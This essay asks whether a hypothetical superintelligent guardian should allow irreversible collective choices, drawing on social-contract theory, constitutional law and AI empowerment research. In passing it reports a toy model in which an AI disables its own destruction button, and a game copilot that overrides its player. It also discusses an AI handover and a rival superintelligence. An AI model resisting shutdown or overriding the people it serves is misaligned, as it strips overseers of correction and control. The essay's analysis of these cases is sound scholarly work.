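# Whether a superintelligence that protects humanity's future choices should permit irreversible collective decisions

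## How a duty to keep choices open comes to forbid choices

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or institution at almost every task that matters for power. Nobody has built one. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, describes it as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones".

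The values that builders give a superintelligence may stay in force for a very long time, because a system that powerful can protect its own instructions and outlast everyone who wrote them. The feared result is lock-in, a state of society in which nobody inside it can any longer change its values, rulers or institutions. One response is to give the AI no picture of a good world and have it keep humanity's future choices open instead. "Guardian" here means a superintelligence that has this task and the power to carry it out.

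*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes how a much more modest AI with a similar task would act. The AI starts from a wide list of things people might want, without trying to find out what they actually want. It estimates how well each person could bring each of these about, and acts to keep that ability high and fairly spread, both between people and over time. So far the design consists of mathematics and toy examples.

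A guardian could in practice block what billions of people want. A government that refuses a popular demand needs soldiers and officials to enforce the refusal, which fails if enough of them stop working. A guardian with its own factories, networks and machines would need nobody's cooperation. It could also detect early any attempt to go ahead anyway, and cut off the organisers' money or computer chips. Its builders would therefore have to write any limit on its veto into its duty, because no outside force could impose one afterwards.

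This assumes that the builders gave the system the duty they intended. Bensinger and colleagues think that very unlikely with present methods, and expect human extinction if anyone tries. What a guardian should permit matters in practice only if they are wrong or the methods improve.

### Four constitutions, one of them permanent

Suppose humanity lives under one of three constitutions, A, B or C, and can move from any of them to any other. It could also adopt a fourth, D, which nobody can ever leave. Adopting D is a foreclosing choice, meaning that it removes some alternatives for everyone and no feasible effort can restore them. Moving from A to B might take decades and a great deal of money, but people could still move back, so that choice is only hard to reverse.

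The guardian has to decide whether people may adopt D.

| | Reachable today | Reachable later |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian permits D | A, B, C, D | All four until people adopt D, then D alone |
| Guardian forbids D | A, B, C | A, B, C for ever |

No policy can keep every option open if one of them, constitution D, is irreversible. If people are free to adopt D, they might do so and lose A, B and C. The guardian can rule out that loss only by stopping people from adopting D, which removes D as an option. Delay does not solve the problem, because people can adopt D once the delay ends, and a delay that never ends amounts to a ban. The argument holds for any number of constitutions, provided there is at least one that people can enter and not leave.

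"Keep humanity's options open" can be read in two ways, which lead to opposite decisions about D. If the guardian must protect the options people have now, it permits D, because they can then reach four options instead of three. If it must protect the options people have at every later time, it forbids D, because at the worst point on any path humanity might take, people would have one option left if it permits D and three if it does not. If whoever writes the duty doesn't specify a reading, the guardian will choose one.

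How much the choice of reading matters depends on how likely people are to adopt D. If the chance is one per cent in each generation, the chance that humanity is still outside D after *n* generations is 0.99ⁿ, and the expected number of reachable constitutions is 1 + 3 × 0.99ⁿ. This number starts at four, drops below three after 41 generations (about a thousand years) and falls towards one. Forbidding D keeps it at three. With these invented numbers, a guardian that looks a few centuries ahead would permit D and one that looks ten thousand years ahead would forbid it, although the four constitutions are the same in both cases.

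Counting the remaining options leaves out a cost of the ban. Once the guardian forbids D, humanity can move among A, B and C but can never leave that set. This is also a permanent collective arrangement, and nobody voted for it. A defender of the ban can reply that three constitutions are better than one, and that people who can still move between them can correct most of their mistakes. The reply is a strong one, but anyone who makes it must concede that a guardian cannot be against lock-in as such, because its own veto is a rule that nobody inside society can change.

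Counting choices also requires somebody to judge which differences between them matter, and a duty to keep choices open was supposed to spare the builders that kind of judgement. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors for a person whose destination it does not know. Opening all four helps the person no more than opening two, because one of the others is too small to walk through and the last leads to a place the person can already reach. Likewise, if constitutions A, B and C differed only in the design of the flag, D might be the one real alternative, and a guardian that forbade it would be protecting very little.

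### The same problem in small machines

Du and colleagues found a version of the paradox in a video game. In *Lunar Lander*, a player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags, which most people find extremely hard. The researchers gave the player an AI copilot that could not see where the flags were. They rewarded the copilot for successful landings and added a bonus for keeping the craft controllable. To estimate controllability, they simulated ten random continuations from each moment and measured how widely the craft's final positions spread. Twenty volunteers landed 33 per cent of the time with a copilot that received a small bonus, against 17 per cent with one that received no bonus. When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, and in the worst cases it prevented landing altogether.

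A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, while a landed one has used up its options, but landing was the point of the game. The experimenters could correct the hovering by turning down a single number, because they knew that landing was good and could tell when the number was too high. A guardian's builders could turn down a similar number, but they couldn't tell when it was too high, because nobody knows whether D is good. From the outside, a guardian that blocks irreversible decisions forever looks the same as one that is wisely keeping humanity out of a trap.

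Heitzig and Potham's AI asks for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible command, partly because the person may have given it by mistake and partly because waiting leaves the decision in the person's hands for longer. It eventually obeys, because if it never did, the person could not attain the goal behind the command, and the design counts that inability as a loss of power. In one worked example, with a mistake rate of ten per cent and only slight discounting of delayed goals, the AI acts after an order and one confirmation. The formal result covers an AI that gives no weight to people's power at later times, so it belongs with the first reading, which protects options held now.

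The analysis gives a different result when the irreversible command is to destroy the AI itself. For most parameter settings, the AI lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because people who rely on its help would lose that help permanently. This is a toy model with one human and two buttons, but it suggests an uncomfortable possibility. A guardian built this way might let humanity enter D after asking whether it was sure, yet refuse an equally sincere order to dismantle the guardian.

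These examples involve only one person, whereas humanity's choices nearly always involve people who want different things. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built simulated grid worlds in which an AI moves boxes to help one person, the user, while a bystander pursues their own goals in the same space. The AI learned to widen the user's influence over future events. In 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on the conditions, this left the bystander with less influence than they would have had alongside a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Widening one person's options can therefore narrow another's without anyone intending it. However, the AI had no instruction to care about bystanders, so the figures don't measure how often an AI with a duty to everybody would do such damage.

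With D, the people who want it today are in the user's position, and everyone born under it later is in the bystander's. This complicates the most common complaint about a guardian's veto, which is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people against their will and for their own good. Most of us accept such interference with small children and resent it among adults. The veto is paternalistic towards the people who want D if its purpose is to save them from regret. If its purpose is to leave later generations a choice, the guardian is protecting some people from others, as ordinary law does. Much of the disagreement about the guardian is over which description fits.

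A duty to keep choices open could favour the weaker party. Heitzig and Potham's formula does so very strongly. With its inequality setting at 3, no gain to seven other people who each start with one two-way choice can make up for taking away one person's last such choice. Yet they expect problems with population ethics (the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist) once such a formula covers very large groups, and a guardian would have to cover the largest group there is.

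### Four test cases and four answers

Real choices are less tidy than D. Four of them cover most of the ground.

Entrenching a regime or a set of values fits the model most closely. A large majority might write a ruling party or an official faith into the constitution and have machines defend it against every later majority.

A second case is building a rival superintelligence that does not answer to the guardian and could defeat or replace it. Every constitution may still be available on the day people switch the rival on, but they lose the guarantee that those options will stay available, because from then on the rival may decide what remains possible.

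People might also agree, after a fair vote, to a permanent handover, in which an AI gets final authority over humanity's direction on terms that nobody can revoke. A milder version of this idea is already disputed. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that executives at other companies oppose a view common inside the AI developer Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls that framing uncharitable and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has rejected the accusation. Permanent handover poses a problem for a guardian that the other cases do not, because a guardian with an unlimited veto already holds much of the authority that would be handed over.

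The last case is eradicating a disease. If nobody keeps a sample or the means of recreating one, the disease is gone for good, and almost everyone is glad. A guardian that took a ban on foreclosing choices literally would have to stop doctors from destroying the last vials of a deadly virus. Most people will find that absurd, but they then need a reason to treat the disease differently from the regime, and that reason cannot be that only one of the choices is permanent.

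There are four main answers to what the guardian should do when people want a choice of this kind:

- Permit: the guardian lets people make a foreclosing choice when enough of them, with a proper understanding of it, want to.
- Forbid: it blocks the choice however many people want it, so that later generations can still choose for themselves.
- Postpone: it holds the choice back until people have had time to learn more and to show that the wish lasts.
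- Confine: it lets consenting groups bind themselves, as long as each member keeps a secured way to leave and everybody else stays free of the arrangement.

In the model, permission keeps D reachable, a ban makes it unreachable, and postponement blocks it for now. Confinement changes the model itself, because humanity no longer moves together. Some people can live under D while the rest keep moving among A, B and C. Since members of the first group can leave, D is permanent for the group but not for any person in it. That could work for a regime or a faith, and perhaps for a community that wants an AI to rule it. It is hard to see how it could work for a rival superintelligence or the extinction of a virus, which would affect everyone whether or not they consented.

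## The case that a people may bind itself for good

People who would let humanity adopt constitution D usually start from consent. They argue that if the people who will live under it understand it and want it, nobody else, however intelligent, has the standing to refuse them. Lawyers and philosophers made versions of this argument centuries ago, mostly to defend kings.

### Giving authority away

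The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius gave one of the bluntest versions of this argument in *The Division of War Into Public and Private*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on the law of war. He noted that Jewish and Roman law let a person enter servitude under any master he pleased, and he assumed that a whole people may do with its liberty whatever one person may do with his. He concluded that a people may hand over all its sovereign rights to one or more rulers.

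He expected the objection that such surrenders often turn out badly, and answered that every form of government has its dangers. Since people disagree about which form is best, he held that the right to choose depends on the will of the people, not on the quality of their choice. On this view, a guardian's opinion of D is irrelevant, even if correct.

Grotius also denied that a people can take back the power it has given a ruler. He argued that those who set up a power keep control of it only where it depends on their continuing will. He quoted the Roman emperor Valentinian, who told his soldiers that electing him had been their choice, but that whether to grant their requests was now his.

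He wrote that a people might surrender because it faced destruction or famine and had no other way to survive, as when the Campanians gave their city, lands and temples to Rome. Most readers today will doubt that a promise made under such pressure binds the people who made it, let alone their grandchildren. This doubt matters here because a frightened humanity is more likely than a calm one to ask for permanent rule by AI.

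In "Slavery", a chapter of *The Social Contract*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau ridiculed the idea of a people selling its sovereignty to a king. A man who sells himself at least gets a living in return, he wrote, whereas a king gets his living from his subjects. This objection is weaker against a superintelligence, which could run the farms and factories and offer people far more for their sovereignty than any king could.

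Thomas Hobbes reached the same conclusion without the comparison to slavery. In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he starts from an agreement that people make with one another, each with each, to treat as their own the acts of whomever the majority chooses. The rest follows in steps:

- The sovereign promises nothing, so he cannot break the agreement, and his subjects can never claim that he has forfeited his power.
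- The subjects cannot replace him without his permission. Each has promised all the others to obey, so a single objector makes the change a breach of promise.
- Anyone who voted against him must accept the result or go back to a state of war, in which others may kill him without injustice.
- A subject who complains of the sovereign's acts is complaining of something he himself authorised.

Hobbes admits that subjects may be miserable under such a ruler, but thinks the worst government hardly matters beside the horrors of civil war. Much of the argument's appeal depends on that comparison. Avoiding slaughter would be a good reason to accept permanent subjection, but people who want D need another reason if a capable guardian already keeps the peace.

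A guardian could also use both theories to justify refusing permission. If humanity set up the guardian by agreement, Hobbes forbids any new agreement without the guardian's permission. Grotius lets a nation choose its form of government in circumstances such as a vacant throne, but the guardian would already hold power. He also says that a court can remove a legal guardian who mismanages a ward's affairs, but nobody can remove a king on the same ground, because no higher court exists to judge him. A superintelligent guardian would resemble the king in this respect. Anyone who uses Grotius or Hobbes to argue for permitting irreversible decisions therefore has to show that people never gave the veto away, which depends on how the guardian came to power.

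These arguments were once respectable. David Ellerman, in *Translatio versus Concessio*, notes that defenders of autocracy and slavery often appealed to voluntary contracts, express or implied, and not just to force. In response, democrats and abolitionists had to argue that some contracts are invalid even when both sides consent.

The philosopher Robert Nozick nevertheless revived the individual half of the argument in 1974. He argued that a person has rights over himself and may give them up, so a free system would let him sell himself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill had denied. It would also let him bind himself never to do so. Unlike Grotius, Nozick held that a person may make some choices for himself that nobody else may make for him. He observed that if everyone in a free society signed their freedom away, the free system would stop working only until the next generation came of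 age.

He illustrated the difficulty with a fable in which people sell shares in themselves until everybody owns an equal part of everybody. The result looks much like a democratic state. Then some of the young refuse to sign. A few directors argue that the young consented by growing up there, but hardly anyone accepts this. They are allowed to leave, but the only place to go is Mars, where no settlement has lasted more than six months.

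On Nozick's premises, then, D would have no authority over anyone who had not agreed to it, including today's dissenters and everyone born later. His argument supports letting a person bind himself much better than it supports letting humanity do so.

### Ulysses and his crew

A more favorable argument treats binding oneself as a way of using freedom. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later pleas for release. *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of the social theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), explains that individuals usually bind themselves to protect against passion, a change in their preferences, or a tendency to abandon their own plans over time. They may remove an option, make it more expensive or slower to take, or keep themselves from learning that it exists.

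Spinoza applied the story to politics in a passage that Elster quotes. Kings instruct their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks established law. A judge who refuses such a command is still obeying the king, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied.

In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, the philosopher János Kis (2009) explains why Ulysses remains in charge of himself while he is tied up. Ulysses is lucid when he gives the order and deluded when he begs to be released, so the crew follow his considered judgement by refusing. His instructions are also exact, so the crew carry out his will without substituting their own. The crew are to untie him once the ship has passed the island, which matters for D.

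In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, the international relations scholar Krzysztof Pelc (2026) describes a harder question he puts to his students, which is how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story this is easy, because everyone on board knows what the Sirens do. A guardian would hear one generation ask for D and might expect a later one to beg for release, but it would have no known influence like the Sirens' song to show which generation's judgment was impaired.

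In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the legal theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) defended binding constitutions without assuming that anyone is deluded. He asked how government by consent can allow one convention to pre-empt everybody's later consent. His answer, in Kis's summary, is that a crowd cannot decide anything together until it has a procedure for deciding, and gets nowhere if it keeps reopening the procedure. Founders who make the procedure hard to change therefore give later generations an ability to decide together that they would otherwise lack.

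This argument is persuasive, and it explains why a people can be freer with a constitution than without one. But the benefit comes from procedures that are hard to change, and the argument doesn't require them to be impossible to change. It also doesn't extend to other things the founders might like to protect, such as a ruling party or an official faith. Jeremy Waldron, a critic of Holmes whom Kis discusses, thinks that settling a procedure is not self-binding in Ulysses's sense, because the aim is not to exclude any particular decision.

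### Who ties whom

Elster came to distrust the political use of the story. In an earlier book he had treated independent central banks and regular elections as ways for democracies to bind themselves. In the essay *Ulises revisitado*, he says he took this idea more seriously than it deserved. He quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this extreme but probably nearer the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-restraint.

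One of his examples comes from the French Revolution. In 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was sitting. The assembly's 1791 constitution barred the king from stationing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king had no part in making this rule, so the assembly was binding him rather than itself.

In Elster's other example, 51 per cent of a constitutional assembly favours strong property rights and fears that it will soon be in the minority. It can use its majority to write those rights into the constitution and require a 67 per cent vote to remove them. After that, 34 per cent of a later assembly can block the other 66 per cent. One group has extended its power beyond the time when it holds a majority, though an observer might describe this as a people restraining itself.

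The analogy is also weak because a society has little outside itself to bind it. A person can hand control to someone else, but Elster points out that almost nothing outside a society can hold it to its word. The exceptions he gives are international bodies with power to impose terms, such as the International Monetary Fund. Even a clause that cannot be amended leaves people free to act outside the constitution. Daryl Levinson asks in *Parchment and Politics*, a law review article, what could take the place of Ulysses's ropes, and why a popular president would respect limits on what he wants to do.

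A superintelligence might be able to hold a society to a promise forever, against every later majority or revolution. Constitutional history is therefore a poor precedent for D. When past founders declared a rule eternal, their descendants could still overthrow it if they cared enough, so the declaration was much less dangerous than it sounded.

The comparison between a person and a people still partly holds. Elster accepts a few real cases of political self-binding, including that of the Hungarian assembly, which in 1989–90 created a constitutional court with power to strike down parliament's own laws. Kis goes further, replacing the theory's contrast between a lucid self and a deluded one with a comparison of better and worse ways of deciding. A people that expects its later majorities to be rational may still sensibly commit itself to an elected assembly instead of constant referendums,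 because representatives have the time, staff and incentive to inform themselves. An ordinary voter has little reason to study an issue when a single ballot almost never settles the result.

Kis attaches two conditions: the community must treat its members as equals, and citizens must ultimately rule their officials. A permanent handover to AI breaks the second condition outright, and an unchangeable ruling party breaks it as soon as citizens want a different one. Under these conditions, the analogy supports entrenching a fair procedure but counts against the two test cases people most often use it to defend.

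Kis's account also weakens the argument that billions of people can hardly be wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each voter is slightly more likely than not to choose the better of two options, independently of the others, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each voter is right only 49 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. Kis argues that voters' accuracy tends to fall as the electorate grows, because each has less reason to become informed, and that shared ignorance can sway them all in the same direction. Condorcet's theorem therefore seems a poor reason to trust a vote of all humanity on an unfamiliar and complicated regime.

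### A veto that nobody can contest

Suppose 99 per cent of humanity votes for D after years of open debate, and the guardian refuses to allow it. Even people who think D is a terrible idea may feel that something has gone wrong.

Hobbes could not easily explain why anyone would have that feeling before the refusal came. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, he defines liberty as the absence of external obstacles, so a veto takes no liberty away until it blocks somebody. The contemporary philosopher Philip Pettit defends an older, republican idea that being free means having no master. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) quotes his definition of domination, which is that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. "Arbitrary" here means at the interferer's own pleasure,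 without having to follow what the affected people take their interests to be.

A guardian with an unlimited veto would dominate humanity on this definition even if it never used the veto. People would be like the horse in Pettit's example, which Luck (2024) retells in *Freedom, AI and God*. The horse's rider lets it wander wherever it likes, but it wears a bridle and goes only where the rider allows.

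Sparrow rejects the defence that this guardian is kind and follows a fixed duty, replying that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. On his reading of Pettit, people under a power are free only if they can challenge its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Most constitutional courts meet this test to some degree, since citizens can amend the constitution or bring in new judges. Citizens could not change the guardian's duty or replace the guardian. Because only the guardian interprets its duty, that duty gives them no control over how it uses its power.

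This is the best argument for taking the veto away, but it supports permission less than it seems to. A guardian that permits D because it judges this to be right has still made the decision, and people get D only because it lets them. To end the domination, the builders would have to make it unable to refuse. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and concludes that a concern for freedom gives us strong reason not to build one.

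D is also wrong on Pettit's theory, because a regime that nobody can contest dominates everyone born under it, and no later generation could remove a permanent AI ruler. A consistent republican would abolish the guardian's veto and then campaign hard against D. This position is coherent, but it doesn't include a right to bind a people for good.

Luck thinks the argument may prove too much. Its premises also imply that we should not want God to exist, since nobody could contest or overthrow God any more than a friendly superintelligence. Anyone who would welcome a good God must therefore reject a premise, perhaps that we should never want anything to dominate us. This objection will not persuade readers who are content to do without God, but it does show that many people already accept some masters in principle, and for them it matters a great deal how good the guardian is.

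### Today's choice and every later one

The main objection to permitting an irreversible decision is that respecting today's choice may mean disrespecting every later one. Suppose that eight billion people vote on D and that a hundred million are born each year afterwards. Within eighty years, as many people will have been born under D as voted on it, and after that the voters will be a shrinking minority of everyone it has governed.

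Defenders of permission can reasonably reply that every generation leaves its successors a world they did not choose, and that a guardian that forbids D does the same. If every later generation also wanted D, the guardian would thwart them all, while permission would give them what they wanted.

But in that case, a version of D that people could leave would work just as well, because each generation would choose to stay. D's permanence matters only when someone wants to leave. So its defenders have to explain why people today may overrule those who have changed their minds, and I can find only two good kinds of explanation.

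One argument for binding a people permanently is that later generations, like Ulysses at the mast, will be tempted or deluded and will need to be restrained. But when people disagree in good faith, we have no right to treat the earlier majority as the community's true voice and the later one as temporarily mad, an objection Kis attributes to Waldron.

The other explanation is that permanence makes the bargain possible. Two hostile powers might each agree to disarm only if neither could ever rearm. This explanation doesn't require anyone to call later generations mad, and those generations share in the peace. But it covers only cases in which a revocable promise would fail, which is much narrower than a right to adopt D because a great many people want it.

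A guardian that followed permission consistently would allow all four test cases. Ending a disease is the easiest to allow, since hardly anyone will later want it back. Entrenching a regime and handing power permanently to an AI are close to what Grotius and Hobbes had in mind, except that machines replace the king's soldiers in the first case and the king in the second. The rival superintelligence is the hardest case, because people would be agreeing to whatever it later decided to do, and they could hardly understand that choice when nobody yet knew what it would involve.

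To allow the last three, the guardian must assume that consent can include giving up the power to withdraw it, that a large enough majority can consent for the minority, and that the living can consent for people not yet born. Hobbes defends the second assumption on the ground that anyone who joins an assembly has accepted its vote, but this does not support the third, because people who were not alive could not have joined. Without the third assumption, the guardian could still let people enter D, but it would have to offer a way out whenever a new generation came of age, which would make D another constitution that people can leave.

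## The case that no generation may end self-rule

Opponents of D can accept that people understand and want it, but still deny that they have the authority to adopt it. On this view, self-rule belongs to each generation in turn, so a generation that ends it gives away something that also belongs to later ones. The objection applies even if D would be an excellent regime. Mill, Locke, Rousseau and Jefferson all defended something like this view, but some of their arguments are about one person selling himself into slavery, and extending those to a vote of all humanity takes further argument.

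### From one person to a people

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that courts should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Mill says we leave people alone because a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. A man who sells himself makes one such choice and gives up all the later ones. His staying is then no evidence that he finds slavery bearable, because he can't leave.

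The point about evidence also applies to D. If people stay under a constitution they could leave, it probably suits them tolerably well, but once they have adopted D they can't leave, so their staying is no evidence that it suits them. A superintelligence might have other ways to find out how they were doing, but if it found they were miserable, nobody could release them.

Mill raised the slavery case while discussing groups. If a person may run his own affairs, he reasoned, any number of people may jointly settle matters that concern only themselves. They should generally keep their agreements, but they must be able to release one another. Except for contracts about money, he doubted that any agreement should leave a person no liberty at all to withdraw. So he would have had doubts about D even if everyone alive signed it and nobody were ever born again. Since more people will be born, D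 cannot concern only its signatories. Mill also warned that the "people" who exercise power are not always the people subject to it, which is truer of different generations than of people who vote in the same election.

He conceded that ordinary life constantly requires us to accept limits on our future freedom, so the slave contract is an extreme case of something common. His remedy is also limited, since a court that treats the contract as void still lets a man obey his would-be master and only refuses to send him back if he leaves. A guardian could similarly let people live under D's rules for as long as they like, while preventing anyone from making those rules irrevocable.

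John Locke had reached a similar conclusion in 1689 from the principle that nobody can give away more power than he has. A man has no right to take his own life, so he cannot enslave himself by giving someone else absolute power over it. Readers who believe that people may end their own lives will reject the premise about suicide. The argument also rules out only absolute power, not permanent power. Locke accepted the biblical custom of selling oneself into service because the master had to free the servant at a set time, or immediately if he knocked out the servant's eye or tooth. Locke's argument might therefore allow a permanent AI government that could never violate a short list of rights.

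Locke argues in the *Second Treatise* that a legislature holds its power in trust, and that the people keep a supreme power to remove or alter it when it betrays that trust. He adds that a society, like an individual, cannot hand its preservation over to another's absolute will. This argument applies to humanity as a whole, and it is a strong objection to a permanent handover to AI or a rival superintelligence, but a weaker one to an entrenched constitution that gives officials limited powers.

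Rousseau ridiculed the bargain between a people and its king, and he also argued that a people cannot make such a bargain at all. In *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, he writes that a people can say it wants what its ruler wants today, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow, because a will cannot bind itself for the future. He adds that a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people. Taken literally, the claim about the will would mean that no promise is binding. The claim about ceasing to be a people is nearly true by definition, and people who want D may not mind if philosophers no longer count them as a people afterwards.

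Rousseau's remark about children in *The Social Contract* is much harder to answer. Even if a man could give himself away, Rousseau argues, he could not give away his children, who are born free. He concludes that an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, and that it would then no longer be arbitrary. This argument doesn't depend on any view about suicide or what makes a people. It applies directly to collective choices because it concerns what one group may do to another that had no say. It assumes that later generations have a claim against the choice, which some philosophers doubt when the same choice decides who will be born. It also gives no reason to stop a generation that binds only itself.

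### Jefferson's nineteen years

If each generation can bind only itself, its laws ought to expire at some point. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson tried to calculate when. He started from the premise that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and enjoy its produce without owning it, and Jefferson held that this right ends when the holder dies.

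He then took a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon and imagined a society with a constant 348,417 adults over 21, where 23,994 people are born and 10,675 come of age each year. Half of the adults alive at any time would be dead 18 years and 8 months later, which he rounded up to 19 years. By then, most of the people who made a law would be dead. Jefferson concluded that every law and every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, and that anyone who enforces it for longer is relying on force, not right.

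The figure depends on how long people live. If everyone died at 85 and adults were spread evenly over the ages from 21 up, the term would be 32 years. If a superintelligence cured ageing, most of the founders might never die, and their laws would never lapse. Jefferson can hardly have wanted that, and counting people who come of age instead of deaths would serve his purpose better. With 10,675 people coming of age each year and no adult dying, newcomers would outnumber the founders after about 33 years.

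Jefferson anticipated the objection that people who can repeal old laws are just as free as people whose laws expire. He rejected it because factions, bribery and unequal representation often stop a majority from repealing a law it dislikes. If he was right, a regime can escape popular control without being strictly irreversible, and a guardian that blocked only irreversible choices would permit many such regimes.

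Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as laws. In a passage that *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes, he argued that the living who benefit from these improvements owe something for them, and can meet this obligation only by carrying out the wishes that came with them. That is a good reason to repay a loan that built a harbour, and it might also oblige people to respect some of the wishes of those who left them superb machines and medicines. But the obligation is in proportion to the benefit, so it is hard to see how it could justify permanent obedience.

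Jefferson's principle also counts against the guardian's permanent veto, which by his calculation would lapse after 19 years unless the living renewed it. If one generation let the veto lapse and then adopted D, all later generations would lose the right Jefferson was defending. Anyone who accepts his premise therefore has to make an exception for one perpetual law, which prohibits all other perpetual laws.

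### Two kinds of sovereignty

British lawyers have long argued over the same exception. Parliament can traditionally pass any law it likes, except that it cannot bind a future parliament (Institute for Government, *Review of the UK Constitution*, 2023). *Abdicating and limiting Parliament's sovereignty* (Goldsworthy, 2010) sets out the resulting puzzle. If Parliament cannot limit its own authority, that authority is already limited in that respect, but if it can, its authority is unlimited now and might not remain so.

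In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguishes continuing sovereignty from self-embracing sovereignty. Under continuing sovereignty, every parliament has the same full power, so none can reduce the power of the next. Under self-embracing sovereignty, a parliament can also limit its successors permanently, but that power can be used only once. Hart compares these to two ideas of an omnipotent God, one who has the same powers at every moment and so cannot reduce them, and one who can destroy his own omnipotence.

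The two sides of the dispute over the guardian disagree about which kind of sovereignty humanity has. If it is continuing, nobody may adopt D, because it would leave later people with less power than earlier ones. If it is self-embracing, people today may adopt D, and theirs will be the last such decision. Both sides can sincerely say they are defending humanity's full power to rule itself.

Hart denied that logic favours either version, and he even thought that the self-embracing kind might better deserve to be called sovereignty. Which kind Parliament has depends on which rule the British legal system in fact accepts, and it accepts the continuing one. Humanity has no such settled practice, so the builders of a guardian would be choosing a rule, and they couldn't excuse their choice by saying that democracy by its nature forbids or allows D.

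The choice between continuing and self-embracing sovereignty would have to be made on moral grounds, and Rousseau's point that parents cannot give away their children's liberty favours the continuing version. Self-embracing sovereignty gives one generation a power that all later ones lack, and that generation's only claim to it is that it came first. Under continuing sovereignty, every generation has the same power, though slightly less of it, because none may end self-rule.

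Britain's rule needs no veto, because a later parliament can repeal even a statute declared to be eternal. But the rule does not stop a parliament from ensuring that it has no successors. Hart cites the view of A. V. Dicey, the classic authority on the subject, that Parliament could declare its powers at an end and repeal the laws that provide for future elections. Hart suggests that it might then transfer all its powers to another body, such as the Manchester Corporation. Repeal cannot undo a choice that removes the people who would repeal it or their means of doing so, and a regime with machines to defend it could remove both.

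### Clauses that no majority may amend

The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, tried to close this gap. Two thirds of each legislative chamber can amend most of the text, but Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity, the rule that all state authority comes from the people, and the division of the country into federal states.

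This prohibition might not bind the people themselves. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will lapse on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. In its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether even that constitution would have to respect the same principles.

India's constitution has no such clause, so judges developed the prohibition themselves. In the *Golak Nath* case of 1967, the Supreme Court of India held that Parliament could not use its amending power to take away or abridge fundamental rights. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), it voted seven to six to replace this with a narrower rule. Parliament could amend any part of the constitution, including the rights, as long as it did not damage the constitution's "basic structure". Parliament responded in 1976 with an amendment declaring that its amending power had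 no limits and that no court could question its amendments.

In the Supreme Court of India's *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors. vs. Union of India & Ors* (1980), the judges struck down both declarations. Their reasoning went as follows:

1. The constitution gave Parliament a power to amend it. Amending something leaves it in existence, so "the power to destroy is not a power to amend".
2. The amending power is therefore limited, and the fact that it is limited is itself one of the constitution's basic features.
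3. An amendment that removed the limits would destroy that feature, so Parliament cannot use a limited power to make the same power unlimited.
4. Parliament cannot shut out the courts either, because a right is worthless if nobody can enforce it.

The third step prevents a legislature from getting around an unamendable clause by first repealing the clause and then abolishing whatever it had protected.

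The argument depends on its first step, though. The judges derived the limit from their understanding of the word "amend", and they upheld it against a text that explicitly denied it. The Rajya Sabha record *Supreme Court judgement in the Minerva Mils Case* (1980) shows that in August 1980 G. C. Bhattacharya, a member of the upper house, asked the government whether it would nullify a judgment that he thought undermined Parliament's constitutional role. His complaint had some merit, because a court that finds an unwritten limit on a legislature and then forbids the legislature to remove it has given itself the final say.

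The precedent is also weaker for a vote of all humanity than for a vote of a parliament. The Indian court called Parliament the "donee" of its power, meaning that someone else had given it that power on certain terms. People who ask a guardian for D can answer that nobody gave humanity its power. But if, as Jefferson held, the living have only the use of the earth, then they too hold a limited power and cannot use it to make themselves owners. I think this is the right way to extend the legal argument, but no document states the limit, and anyone who rejects Jefferson's premise can reject the limit too.

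### Where a ban would stop

Karl Popper wrote the best-known version of the general problem in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that if a tolerant society tolerates people who mean to destroy it, they may destroy both the society and tolerance. He saw a similar paradox in democracy, because a majority may vote for a tyrant.

Popper thought it most unwise to silence intolerant people while argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He claimed only a right to use force if they abandoned argument for fists and pistols. He dealt with the second paradox by defining democracy as a system in which people can remove their rulers without bloodshed. On this definition, a democrat can consistently oppose a majority that votes this ability away. Popper added that no method of avoiding tyranny is foolproof. A superintelligent guardian might come close, but only as a ruler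 people could not remove, which his definition is meant to exclude.

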